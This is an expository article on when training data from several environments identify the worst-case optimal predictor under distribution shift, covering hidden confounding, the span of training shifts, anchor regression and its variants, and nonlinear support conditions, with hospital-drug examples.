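# When training data cannot identify the worst-case optimal predictor: test shifts in directions unseen in training

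## Worst-case prediction and what it means for training data to identify it

Most statistical prediction methods assume that future data will follow the same distribution as the training data. Worst-case prediction drops this assumption. The analyst specifies a set of possible test distributions and picks the minimax predictor, which is the one whose largest expected error over the set is smallest. The minimax predictor depends on the process that generates the data, and two different processes can produce exactly the same training distributions. If those processes have different minimax predictors, the analyst cannot determine which one to use from any amount of training data.

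Londschien, Burger and colleagues (2025), in *Domain Generalization and Adaptation in Intensive Care with Anchor Regression*, studied prediction across nine databases from intensive care units on three continents, with about 400,000 patients. One task is to predict whether a patient's circulation will fail within the next eight hours. Each database is an environment, a setting with its own distribution of the covariates X (heart rate, laboratory values, drugs) and the outcome Y. The distributions differ for ordinary reasons. A Boston hospital changed its record system in 2008, some hospitals prescribe certain drugs more readily than others, and a database from Zigong in China contains only patients with a suspected infection.

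Londschien and colleagues use the example of vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure, to show why such differences matter. The drug's effect on blood pressure should be much the same in every hospital. But clinicians give vasopressors to severely ill patients, so vasopressor use is also associated with higher mortality, and that association depends on treatment policy. A predictor that puts a large weight on vasopressor use as a marker of severity may do well in the training hospitals but badly in one that gives the drug to milder cases.

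*Invariance, Causality and Robustness* (Bühlmann, 2018) distinguishes the environments in the data from a much larger set of environments that the data do not contain. For example, the data might cover ten countries, and the larger set might include every other country in the world. The aim is a predictor that works for the whole larger set. *Causality and Generalizability* (Jakobsen, 2021) points out that an analyst who knew how likely each test distribution was could minimise a weighted average of the errors. The worst-case criterion does not need these probabilities, but it does need limits on the test distributions, because no predictor can guard against arbitrary change. One common choice is to allow every distribution within a fixed distance of the training distribution. *A causal framework for distribution generalization* (Christiansen, Pfister and colleagues, 2021) instead allows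 the distributions that result from interventions in a causal model, some of which lie very far from the training distribution by any usual measure of distance.

### Causal models, interventions and hidden confounding

A structural causal model is a set of equations, one per variable, that determine each variable from its causes and noise. An intervention replaces one or more of the equations and leaves the others unchanged. In the hospital case, a new prescribing policy replaces the equation for the drug dose but not the one for the patient's physiology.

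The models here have an outcome equation of the form

Y = f(X) + ξ,

where f is the causal function and the noise ξ, with mean zero, collects everything else that affects Y. An unobserved variable H, such as the severity of the illness, may influence both X and ξ. This is hidden confounding, and because of it the usual regression of Y on X does not recover f. The regression function is

E[Y | X = x] = f(x) + E[ξ | X = x],

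and the last term reflects how X and H happen to go together in the training data. An intervention on X can change that term, so the conditional distribution of Y given X can differ between environments even though f and the distribution of ξ do not.

Christiansen and colleagues require only that the model reproduce the training distribution and, through interventions, the test distributions. Its arrows may otherwise be wrong. For instance, some of the covariates may actually be effects of Y, provided that the analyst can rewrite the true system and its interventions in the form above. The framework excludes interventions that act directly on Y or on H. This is a real restriction in medicine, because a hospital whose patients are sicker in ways that the covariates do not record differs from the training hospitals in the distribution of H.

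Kostin, Gnecco and Yang (2025), in *Achievable distributional robustness when the robust risk is only partially identified*, work with a linear version that is convenient for calculation:

X = A + η,  Y = β*ᵀX + ξ.

Here β* is the coefficient vector of the causal function. The shift A is a random vector whose distribution varies between environments. It is independent of the noise pair (η, ξ), which has the same distribution in every environment. Hidden confounding appears as a non-zero covariance between η and ξ.

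### Which predictor is minimax when the model is known

Let θ stand for a model, I for the set of interventions that might produce the test data, and θ(i) for the model after intervention i. The robust risk of a predictor h is its largest expected squared error over those interventions:

R(h; θ) = sup over i in I of E_θ(i)[(Y − h(X))²].

("Sup" is the largest value, or the limit if no single intervention attains it.) The minimax predictor for θ and I is the h with the smallest robust risk. If I contains only the intervention that changes nothing, the minimax predictor is the ordinary regression function E[Y | X = x]. For larger sets, Christiansen and colleagues split the risk under an intervention into three terms:

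E[(Y − h(X))²] = E[(f(X) − h(X))²] + E[ξ²] + 2E[ξ(f(X) − h(X))].

The middle term is the same under every intervention on X. When h = f, the other two terms vanish, so the causal function has the same risk, E[ξ²], in every test environment. For any other predictor, the first term adds to the risk, so its risk can be lower than the causal function's only if the third term is negative enough to outweigh the first. This requires X to carry information about ξ.

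Suppose that at least one intervention in I makes X independent of H, as when a trial assigns the drug dose at random. Under that intervention the third term is zero, so every predictor has a risk of at least E[ξ²]. The causal function's risk is at most E[ξ²] under every intervention in I, so it is minimax whatever the other interventions are.

Christiansen and colleagues prove a similar result for linear predictors when the test interventions create unlimited variation in every direction of the covariate space (formally, when the smallest eigenvalue of E[XXᵀ] has no upper bound over I). The causal function is then the only minimax predictor, even though no intervention removes the confounding. If a linear predictor's coefficients differ from β*, its first term grows without limit as the variation grows, while what it can gain from the correlation with ξ grows more slowly, by the Cauchy–Schwarz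 inequality. Any predictor that matches the causal function in the worst case must stay within a mean squared distance of 4Var(ξ) from it under every intervention, and only β* meets that limit when variation is unlimited in all directions. Bühlmann traces the observation behind these results, that causal relations stay invariant under such changes, to the economist Trygve Haavelmo in 1943.

Real shifts are rarely unlimited, though, and for bounded shifts the causal function is usually too cautious. Kostin and colleagues bound the second moment of the test shift by a matrix M_test, so that E[AAᵀ] ⪯ M_test, and obtain the minimax coefficients in closed form:

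β* + (M_test + Σ_η)⁻¹ Σ_ηξ,

where Σ_η is the covariance matrix of η and Σ_ηξ the vector of covariances between η and ξ. The second part of the formula is the use that the predictor makes of confounding. It shrinks towards zero as M_test grows in all directions, which agrees with the result for unlimited variation.

In a made-up example with one covariate, suppose β* = 1, η and ξ each have variance 1, and their covariance is 0.8.

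| Bound on E[A²] | Minimax slope | Its robust risk | Robust risk of the causal slope, 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no shift) | 1.80 | 0.36 | 1 |
| 1 | 1.40 | 0.68 | 1 |
| 9 | 1.08 | 0.94 | 1 |
| none | 1.00 | 1 | 1 |

For small shifts the gain over the causal slope is large, but it depends on having the bound right. An analyst who expects E[A²] to be at most 1 will choose the slope 1.40, and if E[A²] turns out to be 9, the expected squared error is 1.96, almost double that of the causal slope. Christiansen and colleagues prove more generally that a minimax predictor for one set of interventions is never worse than the causal function on a smaller set, but can be worse once the true set goes beyond the assumed one. They recommend departing from the causal function only where there is reason to think that the test interventions will not go far outside the assumed set.

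### Whether the training distributions reveal the model

These calculations all take β* and the noise covariances as given, but an analyst has only the distributions of the observed variables in the training environments. Kostin and colleagues call two models observationally equivalent if they produce the same training distributions (in their linear setting, the same means and covariances of X and Y in each environment). Jakobsen gives two linear models with a hidden confounder that produce the same distribution of X and Y but differ in the effect of X on Y.

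In the made-up example, two different models produce the same training distribution. Suppose there is one training environment, without shifts, and all variables are Gaussian with mean zero. Call the model above θ₁. Under it, X has variance 1, Y has variance 3.6, and their covariance is 1.8. Let θ₂ be a model with causal slope 1.8, no confounding, and a noise ξ with variance 0.36. It gives X and Y the same variances and covariance as θ₁. These determine a mean-zero Gaussian distribution, so no statistical test on the training data can tell θ₁ from θ₂.

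If E[A²] can reach 9 in the test environment, the minimax slope is 1.08 under θ₁ but 1.80 under θ₂. Using 1.80 when θ₁ is true gives a robust risk of 6.12, when the lowest attainable is 0.94, and using 1.08 when θ₂ is true gives 5.54, when the lowest attainable is 0.36.

This is a failure of identification, not estimation error. A quantity is identified if it has the same value in all observationally equivalent models, so that unlimited training data would determine it. Jakobsen treats identification as a question to settle before considering any estimation method. More patients would make the analyst's estimates of the variances and the covariance more precise. But even the exact values are compatible with both θ₁ and θ₂, so a million more patients from the same environment would not help the analyst choose between slopes 1.08 and 1.80. Data from one environment with a shift would settle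 the choice, because if the mean of X rises by 3, the mean of Y rises by 3 under θ₁ and by 5.4 under θ₂.

Estimation can be hard even when identification holds. Christiansen and colleagues note that the minimax problem has an analytical solution in only a few cases, and that a finite sample always lies in some bounded region, even if the distribution it was drawn from has unbounded support.

Training data can identify the minimax predictor even when they don't identify the causal function. For example, with no test shift, θ₁ and θ₂ have the same minimax slope, 1.80, though their causal slopes are 1 and 1.80. More generally, in linear models the training distributions determine the minimax predictor whenever the test shifts stay within the span of the training shifts. In nonlinear models, the support of the training data plays a comparable role.

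### Distribution generalization

Christiansen and colleagues turn this into a definition. It concerns a training distribution P, a class of models that the analyst considers possible, and a set I of test interventions. (Several training environments fit in too, since an observed variable Z from outside the system can serve as the label of the environment.) The pair of P and the model class admits distribution generalization to I if

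for every ε > 0 there is a predictor h such that
R(h; θ) − inf over h′ of R(h′; θ) ≤ ε
for every model θ in the class that produces P.

"Inf" is the smallest robust risk that any predictor attains, or the limit that robust risks approach if none attains it. The condition requires that, for any positive tolerance, a single predictor has robust risk within that tolerance of the infimum in every model that fits the training distribution. The predictor may depend on the tolerance but not on the model, because the analyst does not know which model is true. The condition allows a tolerance because a minimax predictor may not exist. If one predictor is exactly minimax in all the equivalent models, the condition holds.

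The left-hand side of the inequality is the regret of h, its robust risk minus the smallest robust risk attainable under the same model. In the example with E[A²] up to 9, a predictor with slope b has regret 10(b − 1.08)² under θ₁ and 10(b − 1.80)² under θ₂. The larger of the two regrets is smallest at b = 1.44, where both are about 1.3, so these two models alone make the condition fail for a tolerance of 1. A model with any other causal slope β also fits the training distribution if the covariance of η and ξ is 1.8 − β and the variance of ξ is 0.36 + (1.8 − β)². The minimax slopes of these models, 0.9β + 0.18, take every real value. If the class contains all of these models, then for any predictor and any bound, the predictor's regret exceeds the bound under some model that fits the training distribution. Christiansen and colleagues give this setting, a linear Gaussian model with one covariate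 and no exogenous variable, as a case in which generalization fails.

Because the definition is about regret, it does not guarantee a small error. If ξ has a large variance, a predictor can have zero regret in every equivalent model and still predict poorly. The definition also allows the attainable risk to differ between equivalent models, in which case the analyst would know the right predictor without knowing how well it will do. Nor does the definition require the training data to determine the test distributions. Christiansen and colleagues show that generalization follows when the training data do determine them, but can also hold when they do not.

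Whether the training data identify the worst-case optimal predictor depends on the model class as much as on the data. If an analyst can rule out hidden confounding on medical grounds, only θ₂ remains, and the slope 1.80 is minimax for every bound on the shift.

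## Linear models: only the shift directions present in training are settled

Take two covariates, X₁ = A₁ + η₁ and X₂ = A₂ + η₂. The noise variables η₁ and η₂ are independent, with mean zero and variance 1, and so is a further noise variable ν. In the training environments only X₁ shifts, so A₂ = 0 and X₂ = η₂. Consider two models of the outcome:

Model 1: Y = X₁ + η₂ + ν
Model 2: Y = X₁ + X₂ + ν

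In Model 1, X₂ has no effect on Y, and they are correlated only because η₂ affects both. For instance, X₂ might be the dose of a useless drug that clinicians give to severely ill patients, and η₂ the severity of their illness. In Model 2, the drug raises Y by one unit per unit of dose. But X₂ equals η₂ in every training environment, so both models give the same Y for every patient, and no amount of training data can distinguish them.

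Now suppose that the test hospitals also vary the dose for reasons unrelated to severity, so that A₂ has a second moment E[A₂²] of up to 9. The predictor X₁ + bX₂ then misses Y by (1 − b)η₂ + ν − bA₂ in Model 1 and by (1 − b)(A₂ + η₂) + ν in Model 2. Its robust risks are

Model 1: (1 − b)² + 1 + 9b²
Model 2: 10(1 − b)² + 1.

The minimax choice is b = 0.1 in Model 1, with a risk of 1.9, and b = 1 in Model 2, with a risk of 1. A coefficient other than 1 on X₁ would increase the risk in either model. An analyst who uses 0.1 when Model 2 is true has a risk of 9.1, and one who uses 1 when Model 1 is true has a risk of 10. An intermediate b helps, but for every b the regret is at least 2.025 in one of the two models.

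If the test environment shifts X₁ instead, the predictor X₁ + X₂ is optimal in both models. Its error is exactly ν, however large the shift, and no predictor can do better because ν is independent of everything else. The analyst can therefore choose the best predictor without knowing whether the drug works.

For shifts in X₂, the size matters as well as the direction:

| Bound on E[A₂²] | Minimax b in Model 1 | Minimax b in Model 2 | Regret from using the other model's b |
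|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.91 | 1 | 0.01 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 9 | 0.10 | 1 | 8.1 |
| 99 | 0.01 | 1 | 98 |

When the unseen shift is small, a wrong choice between these two models raises the worst-case error very little, but this depends on there being only two models. The equation Y = X₁ + cX₂ + (1 − c)η₂ + ν fits the training data for every number c, and with E[A₂²] up to 0.1 the minimax b is (1 + 0.1c)/1.1. If nothing limits c, b can be any real number, so even a slight shift in X₂ leaves the minimax predictor undetermined.

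### What differences between environments reveal

Kostin and colleagues prove the general result for the linear model X = A + η, Y = β*ᵀX + ξ with any number of covariates. Let A_e be the shift in training environment e, with mean μ_e, covariance matrix Σ_e and second moment M_e = Σ_e + μ_eμ_eᵀ. Assume for now that one environment, labelled 0, has no shift. The training shift span S is the range of the sum of the matrices M_e, so it contains every direction in which some training environment moved the covariates, and all linear combinations of these directions.

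The analyst can compute the following moments from the training distributions:

E[X₀X₀ᵀ] = Σ_η
E[X_eX_eᵀ] = M_e + Σ_η
E[X₀Y₀] = Σ_ηβ* + Σ_ηξ
E[X_eY_e] = (M_e + Σ_η)β* + Σ_ηξ.

Subtracting the first line from the second gives M_e. Subtracting the third from the fourth gives M_eβ*, because the confounding term Σ_ηξ is the same in both environments and cancels. Together, M_e and M_eβ* determine the part of β* that lies in the range of M_e. For example, if environment e differs from the unshifted one only by a fixed displacement μ, the analyst learns the single number μᵀβ*, the effect on Y of moving the covariates by μ. All the environments together determine the projection of β* onto S.

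Training data contain no information about the rest of β*. To see why, take any vector α orthogonal to S. No training shift has a component along α, so αᵀA_e = 0 and αᵀX_e = αᵀη in every training environment. The outcome equation can therefore absorb α without any change in Y:

Y = β*ᵀX + ξ = (β* + α)ᵀX + (ξ − αᵀη).

The right-hand side is again a model of the required form. Its causal coefficients are β* + α, and the joint distribution of η and its outcome noise, ξ − αᵀη, is the same in every environment. The confounding changes to compensate for the new coefficients, with the covariance between η and the outcome noise going from Σ_ηξ to Σ_ηξ − Σ_ηα. In the two-covariate example, α = (0, 1) turns Model 1 into Model 2 by changing the coefficients from (1, 0) to (1, 1) and the noise from η₂ + ν to ν.

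### When the minimax predictor is the same in all equivalent models

As before, a matrix M bounds the second moment of the test shift: E[AAᵀ] ⪯ M. A predictor with coefficients b misses Y by (β* − b)ᵀ(A + η) + ξ. Because A is independent of the noise, the largest expected squared error is

R(b) = (β* − b)ᵀ(M + Σ_η)(β* − b) + 2(β* − b)ᵀΣ_ηξ + Var(ξ),

which a shift with second moment exactly M attains. Setting the derivative with respect to b to zero gives (M + Σ_η)(b − β*) = Σ_ηξ, which leads to the closed form from the previous section,

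b = β* + (M + Σ_η)⁻¹Σ_ηξ.

These are also the coefficients that ordinary least squares would produce from unlimited data in the most extreme allowed test environment.

Replacing β* by β* + α and Σ_ηξ by Σ_ηξ − Σ_ηα changes this formula by

α − (M + Σ_η)⁻¹Σ_ηα = (M + Σ_η)⁻¹Mα.

The change is zero exactly when Mα = 0. The minimax predictor is identified only if this holds for every α orthogonal to S. Since M is symmetric, this is equivalent to the range of M lying inside S. So training data determine the minimax predictor if and only if the test shifts stay in the span of the training shifts. Kostin and colleagues state the result for bounds M that split into a part inside S and a part orthogonal to it, but the same algebra works for any M.

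When the condition holds, the analyst also knows how well the minimax predictor will do. The robust risk is the sum of two terms,

R(b) = E₀[(Y − bᵀX)²] + (β* − b)ᵀM(β* − b),

where E₀ is the expectation in the unshifted environment. The analyst can compute the first term from the training data. The second is the extra error that the test shift causes by acting on the difference between b and β*, and if the range of M lies in S, it involves only the part of β* that the analyst knows. Distribution generalization alone does not require this. When M reaches outside S, the second term differs between equivalent models. With no limit on β*, it can be as large as one likes, and so the predictor that Kostin and colleagues propose for this case needs an assumed bound on the length of β*.

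### What counts as a direction seen in training

The causal coefficients are identified only if S is the whole covariate space. Kostin and colleagues point out that this is the econometric setting of instrumental variables, in which exogenous variables that affect Y only through X move X in as many independent directions as there are covariates. Training shifts in a few directions are enough to identify the minimax predictor if the test shifts stay within those directions. An analyst who wants to identify the minimax predictor can therefore either collect more varied training environments or justify assuming a narrower set of test shifts.

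Training data can leave the minimax coefficients undetermined even if every covariate has shifted in training. Suppose that training hospitals that give more of one drug always give equally more of a second. Both doses vary in training, but S contains only the direction (1, 1). Let the noise in the two doses be uncorrelated, with variance 1 each. An unconfounded model with effects (1, 1) then fits the training data as well as a model with effects (2, 0) and suitable confounding. If test hospitals vary the first drug alone, with a second moment of up to 9, the minimax coefficients are (1, 1) in the unconfounded model and (1.9, 1) in the confounded one. If test hospitals vary both drugs together as in training, the minimax coefficients are (1, 1) in both models.

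Within S, the size of the training shifts does not affect identification. In a linear model with unlimited data, a training environment that raises the mean of X₁ by 0.1 is enough to determine the best response to a test environment that raises it by 100. With finite data, smaller training shifts give much less precise estimates. In the opening example, suppose we have 10,000 patients from an unshifted environment and 10,000 from a shifted one, and we estimate the effect of X₁ by dividing the difference in mean Y by the difference in mean X₁. The standard error is about 0.007 if the shift is 3, but about 0.2 if the shift is 0.1. A large test shift in a direction where the training shifts were very small would multiply that error.

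In practice, the analyst also has to estimate which directions count as seen. Sample covariance matrices from two environments differ at least slightly in every direction, even if the true matrices differ in only one, so a naive estimate of S tends to be the whole space. Kostin and colleagues note that the analyst can estimate S consistently if the number of shifted dimensions is known, or if the large eigenvalues of the estimated shift matrix are well separated from the small ones. Otherwise the analyst has to choose a cut-off between seen and unseen directions.

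Environments that differ only in their means cover few directions, because each one other than the reference adds at most one direction to S. Nine intensive care databases that differed only in their means would cover at most eight directions, however many patients they contained. In a simulation by Kostin and colleagues with 15 covariates and six random mean shifts, the training environments left nine directions uncovered. An environment whose variances and covariances also change can add several directions at once.

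### Why wide coverage of the covariate values is no substitute

Under hidden confounding, training data without shifts do not identify the worst-case optimal predictor, however much X varies. If all the noise in the opening example is Gaussian, every pair of values (x₁, x₂) has positive density in training, and the training distribution determines the regression function everywhere as E[Y | X = x] = x₁ + x₂. Under Model 1, however, a Gaussian test shift A₂ of variance 9 changes the regression function to x₁ + 0.1x₂, because severity then accounts for only a tenth of the variance in the dose. The training data contain plenty of patients with high doses, but all of them received those doses because they were severely ill.

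If the analyst could rule out confounding, the training regression function would be the causal function. Full support would then be enough to determine the minimax predictor for every shift in X.

### When every training environment has shifts

An unshifted environment is a convenient assumption, but real hospitals rarely include one that could serve as a neutral baseline. Without it, Kostin and colleagues choose one of the training environments as the reference, and only differences from that environment count. Differences in means between environments e and f reveal (μ_e − μ_f)ᵀβ*, and differences in covariances reveal (Σ_e − Σ_f)β*. A shift that is present to the same degree in every environment reveals nothing. If all the training hospitals varied the dose X₂ at random with variance 1, for instance, that variation would be part of the ordinary noise in X₂ as far as the analyst could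 tell, and the effect of X₂ would remain unidentified. (The analyst could learn the effect if the hospitals had recorded the random part of each dose, because it would then be an observed exogenous variable.)

The theorem covers test distributions that arise from the reference distribution through a further additive shift, provided that the shift lies in the span of the differences between the training environments. Kostin and colleagues suggest using the environment with the smallest overall variance as the reference, because the theorem would not cover a test environment with less variation than the reference. With only one training environment, there are no differences, so every direction is unseen.

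### Anchor regression and its restriction to the span

Rothenhäusler, Meinshausen and colleagues (2019), in *Anchor regression*, turned the same idea into a method that does not require the analyst to estimate β* or the noise covariances. They assume that the analyst observes an exogenous variable Z, which they call an anchor. It may be a measured quantity or simply a label for the hospital, the period or the experimental batch. The covariates, the outcome and the hidden variables H follow the linear model

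(X, Y, H)ᵀ = B(X, Y, H)ᵀ + KZ + ε,

in which the matrix B holds the effects of the variables on one another, the matrix K holds the effects of Z on each of them, and the noise ε is independent of Z. All variables have mean zero. Feedback loops are allowed, provided that the equations have a unique solution.

For a predictor with coefficients b, write r = Y − bᵀX for the residual. Anchor regression splits r into its mean given Z and the remainder, and penalises the first part with a weight γ:

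minimise over b: E[(r − E[r | Z])²] + γE[(E[r | Z])²].

With γ = 1 this is ordinary least squares. As γ grows, the method increasingly forces the mean residual towards zero for every value of Z. In the limit it gives the instrumental variables estimate, if that estimate is unique.

The main theorem of Rothenhäusler and colleagues is that this penalised loss equals a robust risk. For every b,

E[(r − E[r | Z])²] + γE[(E[r | Z])²] = sup over v in C_γ of E_v[(Y − bᵀX)²],

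where E_v is the expectation after a vector v has replaced KZ in the model, and C_γ contains the vectors with vvᵀ ⪯ γK E[ZZᵀ]Kᵀ. The proof takes a few lines. Solving the linear model shows that r = wᵀ(KZ + ε) for some vector w that depends on b. Here wᵀKZ is the mean of r given Z, and wᵀε is the remainder. When v replaces KZ, the expected squared residual is E[(wᵀε)²] + (wᵀv)², and the largest value of (wᵀv)² over C_γ is γE[(wᵀKZ)²].

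The left-hand side of the theorem contains only observable quantities, so the training distribution identifies the minimax predictor even when it does not identify B, K or the causal effects. But every v in the protected set C_γ lies in the span of the columns of K, which is the span of the shifts that Z can produce. Increasing γ enlarges the set only within that span.

Rothenhäusler and colleagues give an example of the benefit within the span. Z takes the values 1 and −1 with equal probability, X = Z + H + ε_X and Y = X + 2H + ε_Y, with standard Gaussian noise and a standard Gaussian confounder H. The causal coefficient is 1, ordinary least squares gives 1.67, and anchor regression with γ = 5 gives 1.29. If a test intervention sets Z to 1.8, the expected squared error is 5.00 for the causal coefficient, 4.66 for least squares and 4.28 for anchor regression. With γ = 5, the guarantee covers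 shifts of up to √5 (about 2.24).

The two-covariate example shows what happens outside the span. Let Z be the environment label, and let it shift the mean of X₁ only, with second moment m. The anchor regression loss is then

(1 + γm)(1 − b₁)² + (1 − b₂)² + 1

in both Model 1 and Model 2, and its minimum is at b = (1, 1) for every γ. An analyst who worries about new hospitals and raises γ as a precaution gains no protection against a shift in X₂. Under Model 1, with E[A₂²] = 9, the expected squared error is 10 whatever the value of γ.

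The anchor regression guarantee is broader in one respect than the proposition of Kostin and colleagues. It allows the anchor to act directly on Y and on the hidden variables, and the protected set then includes shifts in them. For example, if some training hospitals have sicker patients in ways that the covariates do not record, the guarantee covers test hospitals that differ in the same way. However, when the anchor acts directly on Y or the hidden variables, the causal coefficients are no longer identified, even in the limit of large γ. They would be a poor choice for such shifts anyway. Rothenhäusler and colleagues construct an example in which the test intervention shifts the hidden confounder, and the causal coefficient predicts worse than both least squares and anchor regression over the whole range of shifts that they examine.

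### Shifts in variance and rare shifts

When Z is an environment label, anchor regression uses only differences in means between environments. Suppose the two-covariate example has an additional training environment in which A₂ has mean zero and variance 1. The covariance between X₂ and Y in that environment is 1 under Model 1 and 2 under Model 2, so the analyst can now tell the models apart. Anchor regression does not use this difference, because the mean of X₂ has not changed.

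Shen, Bühlmann and Taeb developed a method called distributionally robust invariant gradients, or DRIG, that uses changes in variance as well. As Kostin and colleagues describe it, DRIG takes a reference environment with mean shift zero and shift covariance Σ₀, and it protects against test shifts with

E[AAᵀ] ⪯ γ Σ_e w_e(Σ_e − Σ₀ + μ_eμ_eᵀ),

where the first Σ_e on the right denotes a sum over the training environments and w_e is the share of the data from environment e. The method requires the second moment of the reference shift to be no larger, in any direction, than the average second moment of the training shifts. Kostin and colleagues show that under this condition the protected shifts again lie within S. So DRIG can protect against more directions than anchor regression on the same data, because S now includes directions in which only the variance changed. It cannot protect against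 directions in which neither the mean nor the variance changed. The DRIG framework also allows additive shifts in Y and H, but according to Kostin and colleagues its identification results hold only for interventions on X.

Anchor regression protects against the shifts in a set C_γ, an ellipsoid whose proportions reflect the average second moment of the training shifts. A large shift that occurs in few environments has little influence on this average, so the analyst can cover it only with a large γ, which also enlarges the ellipsoid in every other direction seen in training. Londschien (2026), in *CVaR anchor regression protects against rare shifts*, changes this shape by replacing the average of the squared mean residuals with their conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average over the worst fraction q of the environments. Setting q = 1 gives ordinary anchor regression.

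Londschien's example has two covariates. Nine tenths of the training data have shifts of (1, 0) or (−1, 0), and one tenth have shifts of (0, 3) or (0, −3). The average second moment is 0.9 in both directions, so anchor regression needs γ = 10 to cover the rare shifts. It then protects against a circle of shifts that includes shifts of size 3 in the first direction, although the training shifts in that direction never exceed 1. With q = 0.1 and γ = 1, the CVaR version protects against shifts in the diamond whose corners are the four training shifts. It therefore covers the rare shifts while losing less accuracy in the common environments than anchor regression does. This gain depends on the shape of the shift distribution. If the training shifts have a centred elliptical distribution, such as a Gaussian, the CVaR version is the same as anchor regression with a different γ.

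The guarantee also holds when some environments are noisier than others, as long as the noise is uncorrelated with the anchor. However, it then bounds the error under a covered shift with the average noise of the training data, so it does not bound the error in a hospital with both a covered shift and unusually noisy outcomes.

This change of shape adds no new directions. Londschien proves that the protected set for a given q and γ lies inside the protected set of ordinary anchor regression with penalty γ/q, which itself lies in the span of the training shifts. In the two-covariate example with shifts only in X₁, the CVaR version would also give the coefficients (1, 1).

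### Which premises the result needs

Kostin and colleagues derive their result by assuming that the outcome equation is linear, that the shifts add to the covariates and leave the noise unchanged, that the hidden confounding can take any form, and that no intervention acts on Y. Some of these assumptions support the claim that shifts inside S are settled, and others support the claim that shifts outside S are not.

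For shifts inside S, linearity allows an analyst to infer the effect of a large shift from a small one in the same direction. This inference fails if the outcome equation may be nonlinear beyond the range of the training data. The claim that training data cannot settle shifts outside S does not depend on linearity. If the analyst also considers nonlinear models, Model 1 and Model 2 still fit the training data and still disagree about X₂, and the additional models can only increase the disagreement.

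Excluding interventions on Y is similar. Suppose that the means of X₁ and Y both rise by 3 in a training environment. If nothing acted on Y directly, the effect of X₁ on Y is 1. If direct interventions on Y are possible, the effect could also be zero, with an intervention raising Y by 3. A test shift in X₁ alone would then change Y in the first case but not in the second, even though X₁ shifted in training. The anchor regression guarantee still holds because it covers only test shifts that move X₁ and Y together in the proportions seen in training. Allowing interventions on Y therefore weakens the positive claim but not the negative one.

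Both claims depend on the premise about how shifts act. Suppose the dose X₂ varies more in the test hospitals because they treat a wider range of severity under the same prescribing policy. The extra variation then comes from η₂, not A₂. X₂ still equals η₂, the two models still give the same outcomes, and b = 1 is minimax in both. The training data therefore determine the best predictor, even though the spread of X₂ exceeds any in the training data. The shift in the opening example is harmful because it changes the dose independently of severity.

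The "only if" depends most on the premise that confounding is unrestricted. The argument replaces β* by β* + α and adjusts the confounding to compensate, so it fails if the analyst has reason to exclude the adjusted confounding. In the simplest case, the analyst knows that there is no confounding. Then Σ_ηα must be zero, and α must be zero too because Σ_η is invertible, so a single environment without any shifts identifies β*.

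Weaker restrictions can have nearly the same effect when there are many covariates. Bühlmann and Ćevid (2020), in *Deconfounding and Causal Regularization for Stability and External Validity*, consider dense confounding, where hidden variables affect a large share of the covariates, in a single environment. Suppose that one hidden variable with variance 1 influences each of p covariates with strength about 1 and Y with strength δ. The coefficients of ordinary least squares, with unlimited data, then differ from β* by a vector of length about |δ|/√p. With 10,000 covariates, this is about a hundredth of |δ|. The difference is small because the regression can reconstruct the hidden variable almost completely from the many covariates it influences, with only a tiny weight on each.

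Estimation from finite data is harder because there may be more covariates than patients. Bühlmann and Ćevid describe a remedy that first caps the singular values of the data matrix at their median, because dense confounding is concentrated in the largest ones. It then applies the lasso, a regression method that sets many coefficients to zero. If only a few covariates have a causal effect and some technical conditions hold, the estimation error shrinks at the rate √(log p / n) for p covariates and n observations, the same rate as without confounding.

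This does not contradict the theorem, because the assumptions restrict both β* and the confounding, which rules out alternatives β* + α that the "only if" part relies on. With a fixed set of covariates, β* is still not identified in the strict sense, because a bias of order |δ|/√p remains. The bias disappears only as the number of covariates grows, and with three or four covariates it may be as large as the effects the analyst wants to estimate.

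## Nonlinear models: the support of the training data takes the place of the span

If we know a linear function's values on a set of points that spans the covariate space, we know the function everywhere. This is why, in a linear model, a small shift in training can determine the response to a large shift in the same direction. But if we assume only that f is continuous, f(5) could be any number even when we know f at every dose between 0 and 4. So when f may be nonlinear, the training data must cover the covariate values that occur at test time as well as the directions of the shifts.

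The support of X is the smallest closed set that contains X with probability one. Christiansen and colleagues call a set of test interventions support-reducing if the support of X under every intervention lies inside the training support, and support-extending if some intervention can produce values of X outside the training support.

Under hidden confounding, covering the right values is not sufficient either, as the two-covariate example with Gaussian noise showed. The nonlinear theorems therefore also assume that all observationally equivalent models have the same f on the training support. This holds if the analyst can rule out confounding, or if an exogenous variable Z moves X in enough ways to identify f. Both conditions rest on assumptions about the causal system, and Jakobsen stresses that inferring causal effects from observational data always requires some assumptions that the data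 cannot falsify.

### Interventions that remove or preserve confounding

The models in this section have the form

X = g(Z) + η,  Y = f(X) + ξ,

where g describes how the exogenous variable moves the covariates. The hidden variable H may affect both η and ξ, which have mean zero, and Z is independent of both. An intervention on X replaces the first equation. Christiansen and colleagues distinguish two types of intervention by what happens to the influence of H:

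- A confounding-removing intervention makes X independent of H. An example is a trial that assigns doses at random.
- A confounding-preserving intervention computes the new X from Z, g(Z), η and fresh independent noise, by a rule that is the same in every model. H can then influence the new X only through η, as it did in training. An example is a guideline that tells clinicians to halve whatever dose they would have given.

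Setting every dose to the same fixed value is an intervention of both types. Some interventions are of neither type, such as a protocol that computes the dose directly from H. A set of interventions is well-behaved if all of them preserve confounding or at least one removes it.

### When the test covariates stay inside the training support

Christiansen and colleagues prove that distribution generalization, in the sense of the first section, holds for a well-behaved, support-reducing set of interventions on X if f is identified on the training support. Neither f nor g has to be linear.

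A made-up example shows how the proof works for interventions that preserve confounding. Suppose that

X = 2 + Z + η,  Y = X² + ξ,  ξ = 2η + ν.

Z is a recorded random part of the dose, and η is the part clinicians add because of the severity of the illness. Z and η are independent and uniform between −1 and 1, so training doses lie between 0 and 4. ν is independent noise with variance 1.

The analyst can compute E[X | Z] = 2 + Z from the training data and subtract it from X to get η for each patient. Patients with the same η but different Z differ systematically only in dose, so comparing them shows how f changes with dose. The condition that ξ has mean zero fixes the remaining constant. The analyst then knows f on the interval from 0 to 4 and can compute ξ = Y − f(X) for each patient.

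Now suppose the test hospital halves all doses. A training patient with a dose of 3 and an outcome of 11 has ξ = 11 − 9 = 2. At half the dose, the outcome would be 1.5² + 2 = 4.25. Repeating this calculation for all training patients gives the distribution of X and Y in the test hospital, which the analyst has never observed. Ordinary regression on the recalculated data gives the best predictor for that hospital, x² + 2x − 2.

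| Predictor | Formula | Expected squared error after halving |
|---|---|---|
| Best predictor for the test hospital | x² + 2x − 2 | 1.67 |
| Causal function | x² | 2.33 |
| Training regression function | x² + x − 2 | 2.83 |

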